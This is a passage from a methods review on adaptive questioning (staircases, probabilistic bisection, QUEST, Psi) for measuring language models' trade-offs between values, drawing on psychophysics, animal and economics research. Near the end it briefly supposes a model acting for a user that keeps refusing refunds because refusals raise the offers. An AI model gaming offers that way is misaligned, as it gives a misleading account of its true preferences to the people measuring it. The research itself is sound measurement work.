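The program also needs a rule for when the next stake would fall outside the possible range. Kemp and colleagues had to discard three staircases from one participant because repeated errors at low speeds pushed the next speed below zero. In the dilemma about the secret, the program could stop after several consecutive "keep" answers at 10,000 people and report a censored result.

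Reversals at the top of a climb tend to be too high and those at the bottom too low, so Levitt recommends averaging an even number of them. The early reversals are best left out because they depend on the starting point and the large steps. Kemp and colleagues averaged the last four. In a later mailing-list post, *Re: Usual settings for the transformed up-down procedure*, Kaernbach preferred to average every stake after the fourth reversal, including the stake that would have come next. In the example, Kaernbach's method gives 195 people.

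For short runs, fitting a logistic curve is safer than averaging the reversals. In *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator*, Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues (2026) used a staircase only to choose the questions, then fitted a curve to the answers. One reason was that Miguel García-Pérez had found in 1998 that the starting point strongly biases averages from fewer than 20 reversals.

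Their study also shows that 20 answers give a poor estimate of the spread. Truck-driving experts each compared pairs of accelerations 20 times in each of three simulator settings. One driver's smallest noticeable difference, which is proportional to the spread of the curve, came out at 3.9%, 7.4% and 24%. The researchers found no significant difference between the settings overall, and in hindsight they considered 20 comparisons too few.

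**Starting from both ends.** A staircase that starts low and one that starts high have starting-point errors in opposite directions. With human subjects, the experimenter switches between the two at random, because people who recognise the rule can anticipate the next question and adjust their answers. A model that sees each question in a fresh context can't do this, so the program can run both staircases at the same time.

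Starting from both ends also exposes a curve that doesn't rise steadily. DeepSeek V3, for example, tends to reject exactly €10 for an hour's wait. A staircase that comes down from €1,000 and lands on €10 gets a rejection and goes back up. It can stay just above €10, while a staircase starting from €0.10 settles near the fitted price of €1.82. If the two estimates differ by much more than their errors allow, the experimenter should test several stakes between them.

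**The order of the options.** *Utility Engineering* reports that when GPT-4o has no clear preference between two options, it may pick "A" every time. If "A" always means keeping the secret, these answers raise the stake until the model clearly prefers revealing it. Alternating the order prevents this but can cause a different error. Suppose again that a model flips at 150 people in one order and at 270 in the other. Between those stakes, its answers alternate with the order, so the stake goes up one step and back down. A staircase that starts below 150 therefore stays near 150, and one that starts above 270 stays near 270. Running a separate staircase for each order avoids this, and the midpoint of the two results on a logarithmic scale is 201 people.

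If a model's choice flips sharply at 210 people, a staircase with steps of 0.1 eventually alternates between 200 and 251, and more questions add no information. The simulated respondent has only about a 2% chance of alternating between those stakes for eight answers in a row. After such a series, the experimenter should keep halving the step, which makes the staircase nearly a bisection.

### Aiming at a target other than 50%

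In many perception tests, people who guess are right half the time, so the 50% point doesn't measure what they perceive. Hearing researchers therefore developed staircases that settle at a higher percentage. Lilljebjörn and colleagues point to a road study of acceleration that used an ordinary 50% staircase in this kind of test and may have measured differences that the drivers could not reliably feel.

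The best-known method changes how many answers it takes to move the stake. Under the *two-to-one rule*, the experimenter lowers the stake only after two "reveal" answers in a row and raises it after any "keep". If each answer is "reveal" with probability p, two in a row have a probability of p². The stake is as likely to fall as to rise when

p² = ½, so p = √½ ≈ 0.707.

The staircase converges on the stake at which the model reveals the secret 70.7% of the time. Requiring three "reveal" answers gives p³ = ½, so p = 79.4%, and requiring four gives 84.1%. Reversing the two-to-one rule, so that the stake rises after two "keep" answers and falls after any "reveal", gives 29.3%.

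Kaernbach's *weighted rule* moves the stake after every answer but uses steps of different sizes. The average change at the target is zero when

(step up) × (1 − p) = (step down) × p,

so the ratio of the upward step to the downward step must be p/(1 − p). Three to one gives 75%, and two to one, which Lilljebjörn and colleagues used, gives 66.7%. To get the same 70.7% as the two-to-one rule, *A microscopic investigation of the effect of random envelope fluctuations* (2024) used a ratio of 2.41 to 1 in a test of hearing speech sounds in noise. (The equation in Kaernbach's paper has the two steps the other way round, but the worked example agrees with the formula here.)

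In Kaernbach's simulations, the weighted rule needed about 10% fewer questions than the two-to-one rule for the same precision. One reason is that the older rules ignore some answers. If a rule requires three "reveal" answers in a row, two "reveal" answers followed by a "keep" have the same effect as a single "keep".

| Rule | Target chance of revealing | Stake for the simulated respondent |
|---|---|---|
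| Up after two "keep" answers, down after one "reveal" | 29.3% | 163 people |
| Equal steps after every answer | 50% | 200 people |
| Up after one "keep", down after two "reveal" answers | 70.7% | 244 people |
| Weighted, 3 to 1 | 75% | 257 people |
| Up after one "keep", down after four "reveal" answers | 84.1% | 293 people |
| Weighted, 9 to 1 | 90% | 331 people |

A dilemma between values has no correct answer and no guessing rate, so 50% is the natural target for an exchange rate. Other targets can also be useful. An organisation that deploys a model might want to know how many people must be at risk before the model reveals a secret nine times out of ten, because a model that does so only half the time is hard to plan around. The 9 to 1 rule targets that stake directly, but its small downward steps make it slow to come down from a stake that is too high.

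The other use is measuring the spread, or how gradual the flip is. The questions in an ordinary staircase fall too close to the indifference point to give much information about this. Levitt calculates that asking where the model chooses the second option about 16% and 84% of the time is a good compromise for estimating both the indifference point and the spread. This keeps roughly 70% of the best possible precision for each. The rule that requires four "reveal" answers and its mirror image settle at almost exactly those points. For a logistic curve, the distance between the two points is 3.3 times the spread, and the indifference point is halfway between them.

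### Titration in research on delayed rewards

Researchers who study delayed rewards usually titrate by keeping one option fixed and adjusting the other. The *adjusting-amount procedure* changes the size of the adjusted reward, and the *adjusting-delay procedure* changes the wait for it.

*Simple learning models can illuminate biased results from choice titration experiments* (Steele-Feldman and Anderson, 2013) describes a common version for animals, which the psychologist James Mazur introduced in 1984. The animal chooses between two keys that deliver different amounts of food after different delays. One key's amount is fixed, and the other's is adjusted between blocks. Each block begins with forced trials, in which only one key is lit, so that the animal experiences both rewards. Two free choices follow, with both keys lit. If the animal picks the adjusting key both times, that key delivers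 less food in the next block, and if it picks the fixed key both times, the adjusting key delivers more. If it picks each key once, the amount stays the same. The experimenter averages the adjusting amount over the later blocks.

This is a staircase that moves only when two answers agree. If the animal picks the adjusting option with probability p, the amount falls with probability p² and rises with probability (1 − p)². These probabilities are equal when p is one half, so the procedure should find the indifference point. Steele-Feldman and Anderson show that its average can still be wrong, for two reasons.

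One reason the average can be too high is that the animal's preference may change more slowly above the indifference point than below it. The choices then bring the amount back more slowly after an upward drift than after an equal downward drift, so the amount spends more time above the indifference point. The other reason is that the amount can drift a long way up but can't fall below zero.

Neither effect requires the animal to learn slowly, because the proof is for a chooser that remembers only the latest reward from each option. In simulations, longer memories usually made the bias larger, partly because the animal's estimate lagged behind the amount currently on offer. A chooser that always picked the better option would produce no bias.

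Experiments in which both options deliver the same reward directly test for bias, because the correct indifference point is known. The measured indifference points were about 15% too high in Mazur's 1984 experiment and about 33% too high in a 1995 experiment with starlings. Two other studies consistently found errors in the opposite direction, which the models could not explain. Mazur suggested measuring the bias with identical rewards and dividing later results by it, but in the simulations the bias changed when the rewards differed, so this correction would not work in general.

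### Whether the bias affects a language model

A language model that gets each question in a fresh context has no record of earlier rewards. The prompt states both options in full, and one answer can affect the next only by changing the stake. This removes the part of the bias that comes from slow learning.

Asymmetry can still bias a staircase, depending on the scale. The simulated respondent's curve is symmetric in the logarithm of the number of people, so a staircase with equal ratios is unbiased. In the number of people itself, the curve rises more gradually above 200 than below. A staircase that went up and down by 50 people would have an average stake of 205, and with a spread three times as large the average would be 216. The error is small here, but asking more questions wouldn't reduce it. Smaller steps would, as would fitting a curve with the right shape.

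A widely used version of the adjusting-amount procedure has asymmetric steps because it raises and lowers the amount by the same percentage. A rise of 20% followed by a fall of 20% leaves 96% of the original amount, so the downward steps are larger in ratio than the upward ones. In experiments on rats, this version consistently gave results that were too low. By the balance condition for the weighted rule, steps of 20% settle where the second option has a probability of 45%, and steps of 50% settle where it has a probability of 37%. For the simulated respondent, these points are at about 190 and 176 people. Multiplying and dividing by the same factor avoids the error.

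Steele-Feldman and Anderson noted that nobody seemed to have checked after titration whether animals were indifferent at the measured point. With a language model, this check takes 20 more queries. The experimenter presents the choice at the estimated stake in fresh contexts, using both option orders, and counts how often the model picks each option. An indifferent model will pick each option between 6 and 14 times in about 96% of such tests.

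Research on people offers another check for experiments that measure several related indifference points. Franck (2024), in *Quantitative Models of Discounting*, analyses data from 106 people who completed a titrating questionnaire at six delays from one day to five years. The first participant discounted a reward heavily at a delay of one day but hardly at all at one week. Franck notes that a single wrong answer early in a titration can cause a jump like this. A common test flags anyone whose indifference point rises from one delay to the next by more than 20% of the delayed reward, or does not fall by at least 10% of that reward between the first delay and the last. A similar test would work for a model's prices for waiting one, two and three hours, which should rise with the delay.

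### Staircases on language models

No published study appears to have used an up-and-down staircase to measure a language model's choices between values. Leibo and colleagues ran staircases on game-playing agents in 2018, but those were perception tests with correct answers. Each trial was equally likely to use the agent's current difficulty level, the next level up, or a random level no harder than the current one. The agent moved up after getting at least 75% of answers right at the next level, and down after getting less than 50% right at its current level.

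In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) use "staircase" differently, for a moral dilemma that grows more severe over five steps. They gave nine models 3,302 of these dilemmas. One starts with a lost wallet and a reader who needs money, and later adds a stranger with a knife. Every model got all five steps whatever it answered. Each step added a new conflict instead of changing the amount of one thing, so the design can't locate an indifference point. The models' priorities did shift as the dilemmas escalated. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score for fairness rose from 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5.

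The method most similar to a staircase is the binary search by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, which adapts to each answer but never returns to a range it has ruled out. Other recent work still uses fixed lists. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) measured how much money five models considered enough for a user to accept an hour's delay to an appointment, depending on the user's country. Each model was asked about each of 49 offers, from $1 to $25, five times for each of 193 countries. That is about 236,000 answers for each wording of the prompt, whereas staircases of 20 questions would have taken about 19,000.

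The fixed list also limited the prices they could measure, because they recorded any price outside its range as $1 or $25. With one wording, they recorded $25 for Mistral Large 3 for all 193 countries, which probably means only that its prices were above the range. A staircase could have continued past $25 until the model accepted.

A staircase would work well on such choices mostly if the curves rise steadily, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) fitted curves to models' choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. For most of the models, the probability of waiting did not change with the delay and the extra reward in the consistent way theory predicts. Qwen3-8B showed the clearest pattern, but its indifference points differed depending on whether it reasoned before answering. A staircase on one of the less orderly models would still produce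 reversals and an average, but the average would not show that the curve crosses one half several times.

The method is therefore borrowed from research on people and animals and largely untested for language models' values. An inexpensive test would be to take a dilemma that already has a long price list, run a few dozen staircases on the same model, some starting at low stakes and some at high stakes, and compare the results with the price list.

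## Choosing each question from a running probability estimate

A staircase moves one step at a time from wherever it stands. An experimenter can instead combine all the answers so far, by keeping a list of possible indifference points with a probability for each. The next question is the one whose answer should teach the most, and Bayes' rule turns the answer into new probabilities:

new probability of a candidate ∝ old probability × chance of this answer if the candidate were right.

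The sign ∝ means that the experimenter then rescales the results to add up to one. A wrong answer lowers the probability of the true value without ruling it out, and later answers can raise it again. Plain bisection is the extreme case, in which one answer sets the probability of half the candidates to zero.

### Probabilistic bisection

The simplest version needs only one assumption about the answers, a fixed chance p that each one points in the right direction. It works like this:

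1. Spread the probability evenly over the range.
2. Ask at the median, the stake with half of the probability on either side.
3. If the model keeps the secret, multiply the probabilities above that stake by p and those below it by 1 − p. If it reveals the secret, do the reverse.
4. Double everything, so that the total is one again, and return to step 2.

The final estimate is the median. Suppose the experimenter sets p to 0.8, so that the probability on one side is multiplied by 1.6 and the probability on the other by 0.4. The simulated respondent, whose indifference point is 200 people, reveals the secret at 100. This answer has a 5% chance and wrongly suggests an indifference point below 100. The next two answers are correct.

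| Question | People harmed | Answer | Probability that the indifference point is above 100 | New median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 50% | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | reveal (misleading) | 20% | 18 |
| 2 | 18 | keep | 32% | 52 |
| 3 | 52 | keep | 51% | 111 |

A "keep" at 18 people raises the probability of every candidate above 18, including those above 100, so two correct answers are enough to undo the mistake. The fourth question is at 111 people. Plain bisection would have stayed below 100 for the rest of the search.

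### When the answers are close to coin tosses

The chance of a correct answer varies with the stakes. For the simulated respondent, it is 95% at 100 people, 62% at 178 and 50% at 200. Probabilistic bisection assumes 80% at all stakes, even though its questions move toward the stakes where answers are least reliable.

The damage is easiest to see in the *entropy*, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the candidates. If the candidates have probabilities q, the entropy in bits is −Σ q log₂ q. With p at 0.8, each update lowers the entropy by 0.28 bits on average, even if the respondent is tossing a coin, so the distribution narrows by about 18% per question. After 50 questions the experimenter would seem to know the indifference point to within a tenth of a percent, although 50 answers at the most informative stake would still leave a standard error of about 7%.

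Rodriguez and Ludkovski (2017), in *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding*, warn that this naive version asks questions too close to the target and may not converge on it. They ask a batch of questions at each stake and estimate p as the share of answers in the majority. Near the indifference point, that estimate is too high on average. With ten answers at a stake of 200 people, for example, the majority share averages 62% when the true probability is 50%. They also found it helpful to pick the next stake at random from the current distribution instead of always using the median, because this keeps errors in p from building up.

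A stricter repair comes from Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*. They repeat the question at each stake until one answer leads the other by at least

√(2m(ln(m + 1) − ln γ))

after m answers. The chance that the leading answer points the wrong way is then at most γ/2. With γ = 0.4, it is right at least 80% of the time, and the experimenter can safely update with a p just below 0.8. But the test takes at least six answers at every stake. The simulated respondent would need roughly 45 at 251 people and several thousand at 205.

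Because of these long tests, the error shrinks slightly more slowly than one over the square root of the total number of answers. Stochastic approximation, which includes Levitt's c/n staircase, reaches the square-root rate. Frazier and colleagues still see advantages in their method, since it shows how uncertain the estimate is and does not require the user to choose a sequence of step sizes. They also prove that it converges exponentially if the answers stay reliable right up to the target. A model that flips sharply comes close to this case, and a fixed p near 1 is a reasonable assumption for it.

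### The theory of noisy binary search

In 2007, the computer scientists Richard Karp and Robert Kleinberg asked how many queries such a search needs if all we know about the curve is that it never falls. In their problem, n coins are sorted by their unknown chance of landing heads, and the searcher has to find two neighbouring coins whose chances span a range that comes within ε of a target. In a dilemma, each coin is a rung, heads means "reveal" and the target is one half.

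In *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, Gretta and Price compare the number of queries that different methods need. For a target of one half and a small ε, the leading terms are

- bisection with repeats: (ln n / 2ε²) × ln(log₂ n / δ)
- their own method: ln n / 2ε²

where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. For 41 rungs, an ε of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, these come to about 870 and 190. With repeated bisection, the experimenter has to be nearly certain of each answer before moving on, whereas with a running probability estimate later answers can settle the doubt.

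Gretta and Price start with probabilistic bisection at p = ½ + ε but do not rely on the final median, for the reason given above. They prove that if many answers were close to coin tosses, a good share of the questions must have been asked at acceptable stakes. They can then find an acceptable stake by testing a few of those visited.

The leading terms overstate the benefit for short lists. In experiments, the new method needed fewer samples than bisection with repeats only above about 1,000 coins, and 2.3 times fewer with a billion coins. Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms have a better formula for the number of samples than bisection with repeats, but their constants are so large that they need more samples at any realistic list length. With 1,000 coins, one of them needed more than 2.9 million samples, while the other methods needed fewer than 6,000.

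Even 190 queries is far more than a staircase takes, because the bound covers the worst case, in which the answers split 60 to 40 at every stake. The simulated respondent is nearly certain at most stakes, and Gretta and Price leave open how to fully exploit such easy cases. In practice, the way to save queries is to assume a shape for the curve.

### QUEST: letting the curve set the multipliers

QUEST, which Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published in 1983 for vision experiments, replaces the fixed p with a choice curve. The curve gives the chance of the observed answer for each candidate indifference point, and that chance is that candidate's multiplier. The next table shows the multipliers after the misleading "reveal" at 100 people.

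| Candidate indifference point | Fixed p of 0.8 | Curve with s = 0.1 | Curve with s = 0.03 | s = 0.03 with 2% slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 50 people | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 126 people | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 200 people | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 people | 0.2 | 0.00005 | almost 0 | 0.02 |

With the correct spread of 0.1, four "keep" answers at 100 people make 200 at least as probable as 100 again. If the experimenter wrongly assumes a spread of 0.03, it takes fourteen, and the method recovers from a wrong answer little better than plain bisection does. The last column allows for slips by assuming that 2% of answers go the wrong way whatever the stake. No multiplier can then fall below 0.02, so five answers are enough.

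King-Smith and colleagues (1994), in *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method*, note that QUEST assumes the curve has the same shape wherever the threshold lies, the threshold doesn't change during the test, and the answers are independent of each other. QUEST asks each question at the most probable threshold. In exact calculations for up to 20 questions, they found that asking at the median was more precise, and asking at the mean, a variant they named ZEST, was more precise still. Choosing the question that minimises the expected variance was slightly better again but more complicated. Psychtoolbox, a software package for vision research, can place questions at the mode, the mean or a quantile.

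The starting distribution does not have to be flat. King-Smith and colleagues based theirs on 18,944 thresholds they had already measured with the same equipment. This saves questions if the next subject resembles the earlier ones, but it pulls the estimates for an unusual subject towards the average.

### The Psi method: estimating the spread as well

QUEST takes the spread as known. The Psi method, introduced by Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler in 1999, estimates it together with the indifference point:

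1. Store a probability for every combination of θ and s on a grid.
2. For each stake that could come next, compute the chance of "reveal", averaged over the grid.
3. Compute what the grid would look like after "reveal" and after "keep", and the entropy of each version.
4. Ask at the stake where the expected entropy is lowest, then update the grid with the actual answer.

If the spread is still uncertain, the best question often lies to one side of the indifference point, where the answers show how steep the curve is. An experimenter who wants only the exchange rate may not need to know the steepness. In 2013 Nicolaas Prins therefore introduced psi-marginal, which averages over the unwanted parameters before computing the entropy. The Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method* lets the user mark any of the curve's four parameters as wanted, unwanted or fixed.

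*Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on simulated people who judged which of two images was closer. When accuracy rose steadily with the difference in depth, psi-marginal with 60 questions was about as precise as Psi with 120. With 120 questions, psi-marginal was 3.6 times as precise as the method of constant stimuli, which is equivalent to a price list. The fixed list was at a disadvantage because its nine levels covered a range from 1 to 3,000, but an experimenter who knows little about a model's exchange rate would also have to cover a wide range.

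The comparison left out staircases, which are harder to improve on. The 20-question staircase in the previous section had a standard error of a factor of about 1.14, and asking all 20 questions exactly at the indifference point would only have reduced it to 1.11. The running estimate therefore can't add much precision once a staircase is near the indifference point. It helps most when the starting point is far from that point, and it lets the experimenter stop once the distribution is narrow enough.

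Tests on people have given mixed results. When four observers compared the contrast of two patterns, a method much like ZEST estimated their 50% points in 30 questions without noticeable bias. When the task was to detect a faint pattern, the method's estimated thresholds were too high and rose during the experiment, perhaps because the observers grew tired or inattentive. The first result is more relevant here, because an exchange rate is a 50% point and a language model in a fresh context doesn't tire.

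### Adaptive questions in economics

Economists use the same idea to measure attitudes to risk and loss. In dynamically optimized sequential experimentation (DOSE), a program keeps a running probability estimate of a person's risk aversion and loss aversion, and picks the pair of gambles that should be most informative about them. Its developers tried it on a representative sample of about 2,000 Americans and reported that it was faster than standard methods and gave more stable results over time. They classified about half the sample as tolerant of losses, whereas earlier experiments, mostly on students, had found that a large majority were loss averse.

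Paying subjects for their choices can give them a reason to misreport their preferences, a problem vision researchers don't have. Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, describe an experimenter who raises a sure amount until the subject prefers it to a lottery, then pays out one of the choices at random. A subject who understands the rule gains by rejecting amounts they actually prefer to the lottery, in order to get higher offers. Suppose the lottery is an even chance of $1 or nothing, and the final question counts with probability 1 − x, where x is the amount accepted. Someone who cares only about the average payment values the lottery at $0.50 but does best by waiting for $0.75.

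Echenique and Prasad propose two ways to handle exaggerated answers. The experimenter can calculate the true value from the exaggerated one, because people who value the lottery more also hold out longer. Or the experimenter can use a payment rule that depends only on the final decision, which makes it best to answer honestly even in a binary search. A language model that sees one unpaid question in a fresh context gets no later offers, so it has no reason to exaggerate to improve them.

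### Assumptions that can fail with a language model

All of these methods assume that the choice curve crosses one half only once. Chopin and colleagues also simulated people whose accuracy rose and then fell again, as happens when the difference in depth becomes too large for the eyes to combine the images. Methods that assumed a steady rise gave thresholds typically more than 40 times too high, and asking 120 questions instead of 60 did not help. When the assumed curve allowed for a fall, the median bias was below 5%.

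The drawback of the more flexible curve is that it fits random answers more easily. Psi then gave a measurable threshold for more than a fifth of the simulated people who were only guessing. Psi-marginal did so for about 4% with 60 questions and 0.15% with 120. Allowing for one smooth fall may still not be enough for a language model, since DeepSeek V3's rejection of exactly €10 is a narrow dip at a round number.

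A direct check is to ask a few questions at stakes far from the estimate, which an adaptive search seldom tests. For the secret, the stakes could be 10, 50, 1,000 and 5,000 people, with each question asked three times. The simulated respondent would give one or more unexpected answers in about 1% of such checks, so an unexpected answer is a reason to ask more questions around that stake.

The assumed curve can also have the wrong shape. Underestimating its spread does more harm than overestimating it, as the multipliers for a spread of 0.03 suggest. In their version of ZEST, Chopin and colleagues set the spread to twice the human average because this gave less bias than using the average. To check the shape, the experimenter can repeat the search five times and compare the scatter of the estimates with the error calculated for each search. If the calculated error is 5% each time but the estimates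 differ by 30%, the assumed curve is probably too steep or the answers are not independent.

The starting distribution must give the true threshold some probability, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. If a model flips at 50,000 people and the candidates stop at 10,000, the probability concentrates on the highest candidates, and the estimate looks precise but is wrong. Including candidates beyond the largest stake tested avoids this. In the depth simulations, the largest difference shown was 3,000 units, but the candidate thresholds went up to 100,000. If most of the final probability lies beyond the tested range, the result is censored.

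A narrow starting distribution can do similar damage even if it excludes no values. The six models in the study by Cedro and colleagues put prices from €0.20 to €11.09 on the same hour, so one model's price is a poor basis for predicting another's. The experimenter can check for this problem without further queries by recalculating the probabilities from the same answers with a different starting distribution. If the estimate moves by more than its reported error, there are too few answers to outweigh the starting assumptions.

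### Using the method on a model

In much of the research that combines language models with adaptive questions, the model is the interviewer rather than the subject, and it chooses questions to find out what a person wants. How well it does this is a separate question from what its own exchange rates are.

A language model given the same prompt five times at a temperature of zero will give five identical answers, which are only one piece of evidence. Updating on each answer with Bayes' rule would wrongly count them as five independent pieces. The experimenter should either sample at a higher temperature or count each distinct prompt once.

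If the two option orders have different indifference points, fitting a single curve treats the difference as noise. A psi-marginal grid can instead include a shift parameter that raises the indifference point in one order and lowers it by the same ratio in the other. The search then estimates the midpoint and averages over the shift as a nuisance parameter.

Choosing each question takes far less computation than generating the model's reply. A grid of 100 indifference points and 8 spreads, with 50 possible next stakes and two answers, requires about 80,000 small calculations per question. The questions within one search must be asked in sequence, but a program can run searches on hundreds of dilemmas at the same time.

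## Deciding what the model sees of the earlier questions

In an adaptive search, the experimenter has to ask the questions in sequence but can decide how much of the history to include with each one. Unlike a person in an experiment, a language model has no record of the earlier questions unless the program puts them in the prompt.

### Three ways to present the questions

| Presentation | What the model sees when it answers | Can the next stake depend on the last answer? |
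|---|---|---|
| Joint: all rungs in one prompt | Every stake, and the answers it has already written in the same reply | No |
| Sequential: one question after another in a conversation | Every earlier stake and its own earlier answers | Yes |
| Fresh context: a new conversation for each question | Only the current question | Yes |

Joint presentation takes the fewest calls because one reply covers the whole list. But each answer can influence the ones after it, so eleven answers in one reply are closer to one observation than to eleven.

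When each question gets a fresh context, the program stores the earlier stakes and answers, calculates the next stake, and sends the model a prompt containing only the new question. Bisection, staircases and Bayesian methods all work this way, so an adaptive search on a language model can avoid order effects. Fresh contexts also keep the analysis simple. If P(x) is the choice curve, the probability of a series of answers is the product of P(x) for each "reveal" and 1 − P(x) for each "keep". This product is the same whether the experimenter fixed the stakes in advance or chose them along the way, so the same curve-fitting program works for both.

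Information about the other questions can still reach the model. A heading such as "Question 7 of 11" reveals that there is a list, and some chat applications carry notes from one conversation to the next. Mikaelson and colleagues designed their 2026 benchmark to give no hint of other questions, but the prompt for their study of financial stakes described the task as comparing the gamble with "a set of sure options", one by one, and then named only one. This wording reveals that there is a range of options without disclosing what it is. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) was stricter. It put moral dilemmas to ten frontier models in 1.35 million separate requests, with no tools and no standing instructions except one line about the answer format for the two Gemini models.

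The experimenter can use the log of a finished staircase to check whether earlier questions influenced later answers. If they did not, the share of "reveal" answers at any given stake should not depend on whether the previous answer was "keep" or "reveal".

### What the choice of presentation changes

Mikaelson and colleagues presented the eleven rungs of their token gamble together in one condition and separately in another. Claude Opus 5's indifference point differed by 1.459 tokens between the two, about a rung and a half. The indifference points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 were the same in both. The measure is the largest difference between conditions, so it doesn't show which condition gave Opus 5 the higher indifference point.

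Among fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, some older ones came closer to risk neutrality when they could see all the rungs. By GPT-5.6, the average for every model size was within half a token of risk neutrality.

Presentation may still matter despite the three zeros, because a dilemma between keeping a secret and keeping people safe has no expected value to calculate. Opus 5, the only model that moved, also relied less on expected value than the other models in the study.

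In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had each model make 25 decisions about dividing 100 points, either between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, or between itself and another player. They compared putting all 25 decisions in a single prompt with presenting them one at a time, with the preceding dialogue included. Each model went through each version 100 times.

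The researchers scored the choices for consistency on an index from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means that a single ranking of outcomes could explain all 25 choices. A score of 0.74 means that a single ranking could explain them only if the researcher assumes that about 26% of the budget was wasted.

| Model | Two accounts: sequential | Two accounts: joint | Two players: sequential | Two players: joint |
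|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.968 | 0.756 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.994 | 0.889 |

The two small models became much less consistent when they made all the decisions at once. For comparison, people's average scores on the two-account task range from 0.88 to 0.98 across studies. Wang and colleagues recommend the sequential format, partly because it resembles how people take part in experiments.

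That recommendation needs a caveat when the goal is to measure an exchange rate. A model's answers can be highly consistent within a conversation because its preference is stable, or because it reads its earlier answers and matches them. A condition with fresh contexts could have distinguished these explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

Sequential presentation is the right choice when the researcher wants to study the conversation itself. For example, a user who wants the model to reveal a secret may raise the stakes over several messages. An exchange rate measured in fresh contexts predicts how the model responds to the first request, but the model may behave differently as the conversation continues.

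### Comparing the visible rungs

A model that sees several rungs can compare them. That probably helped the older OpenAI models to calculate the gamble's expected value, but in a moral dilemma the model may instead take the list as a hint about which answers are reasonable. If the list runs from 1 to 10,000 people, a model with no firm view might settle near the middle rung, 100. The experimenter can test for this with a second list that runs from 1 to 1,000,000, where the middle rung is 1,000. If the indifference point also moves up, it depends partly on the list. If the program asks each question in a fresh context, changing the range changes which questions it asks but not how the model answers them.

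### Staying consistent with earlier answers

In a conversation, a model may repeat its last choice just because it made it. Suppose that when a simulated respondent picks an option, its log-odds of picking that option on the next question rise by 2. If the number of people rises from question to question, every earlier answer is "keep", and the respondent becomes indifferent at 316 people instead of 200. If the number falls from 10,000, every earlier answer is "reveal", and the respondent becomes indifferent at 126.

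One-way titration also has an error in the opposite direction, because a gradual choice curve makes it stop too early. The two errors can partly cancel. The averages below are for steps of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale.

| Added log-odds for the last choice | Average result, rising stakes | Average result, falling stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as fresh contexts) | 165 people | 241 people |
| 0.8 | 198 people | 200 people |
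| 2 | 261 people | 152 people |

A rising series that ends higher than a falling one is a clear sign of carry-over, since stopping too early has the opposite effect. But agreement between the two series does not rule it out. In the middle row they agree almost perfectly, although the respondent's earlier answers influence every later one. Comparing the results with those from fresh contexts would reveal the carry-over.

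### The pull of the first stake

The first number a person hears can influence their later answers, an effect called anchoring. In surveys about what people would pay for a public good, such as a cleaner river, the interviewer often follows the first price with a higher or lower one. The final valuation tends to lie closer to the first price than it should, which economists call *starting-point bias*. When health researchers ask how many years in full health are worth as much as ten years with an illness, the answer can depend on whether the interviewer raises the number steadily or alternates between high and low ones. The Cape Town price lists that Jack and colleagues analysed also gave considerably different prices in rising and falling order.

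A simple model treats the measured indifference point as a weighted average of the true one and the first stake, x₁:

measured θ = (1 − w) × true θ + w × x₁.

With a weight w of 0.2, the simulated respondent's indifference point is 110 people if the conversation starts at 10 people and 275 if it starts at 1,000. Averaging the two on the logarithmic scale gives 174 rather than 200, because the midpoint of the two starting stakes on that scale is 100.

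Two starting stakes are enough to estimate w. The results differ by 0.4 on the logarithmic scale and the starting stakes by 2, so w is 0.4/2 = 0.2. Solving the formula for the true θ then gives 200 people again. This correction assumes that only the first stake matters and that w is the same whether that stake is above or below θ. A third starting stake would test that assumption, but fresh contexts make the correction unnecessary.

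### Answering so as to get better offers

People can also gain by misreporting when their answers determine the next offer, as with the rising sure amounts described earlier. Echenique and Prasad give another example, with only two rounds, in which a subject bets on one of two events. Suppose she thinks event A has a 30% chance and event B a 70% chance, and she wants the highest average payment.

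In the first round, her budget buys a bet that pays $1 on either event. If she bets on B, the experimenter learns that she considers B more likely. To find out how much more likely, the experimenter makes bets on B more expensive in the second round, so the same budget buys a bet that pays $0.75 on B or $1.50 on A. If she bets on A first, the second bet pays $0.75 on A or $1.50 on B. One of the two rounds, drawn at random, determines her payment.

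Betting on B both times is the honest strategy, and it earns 61 cents on average. Betting on A first and then on B earns 67.5 cents, because the false answer makes the second bet on B twice as valuable. An experimenter who assumed the first answer was honest would conclude that she considers A more likely.

A language model has no payment of its own at stake, but a conversation can still resemble haggling. Suppose a model acts for a user who can wait an hour for a refund. It declines €3, and the next offer is €5. If it declines that too and the offer rises to €8, the conversation shows that refusing raises the offer, and a good negotiator would keep refusing. The staircase would then measure the refund at which the model stops refusing, which may be well above the lowest refund it would otherwise accept for the hour's wait.

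### Recognising the experiment

A list of nearly identical questions looks like an experiment, and a model may answer from what it has learned about such experiments. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* presented eight rows in one prompt. Each row offered a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and an amount in one week, which fell from 20 cents in the first row to 13 in the last. Each model named the row where it would switch to waiting, and the researchers then asked for an explanation.

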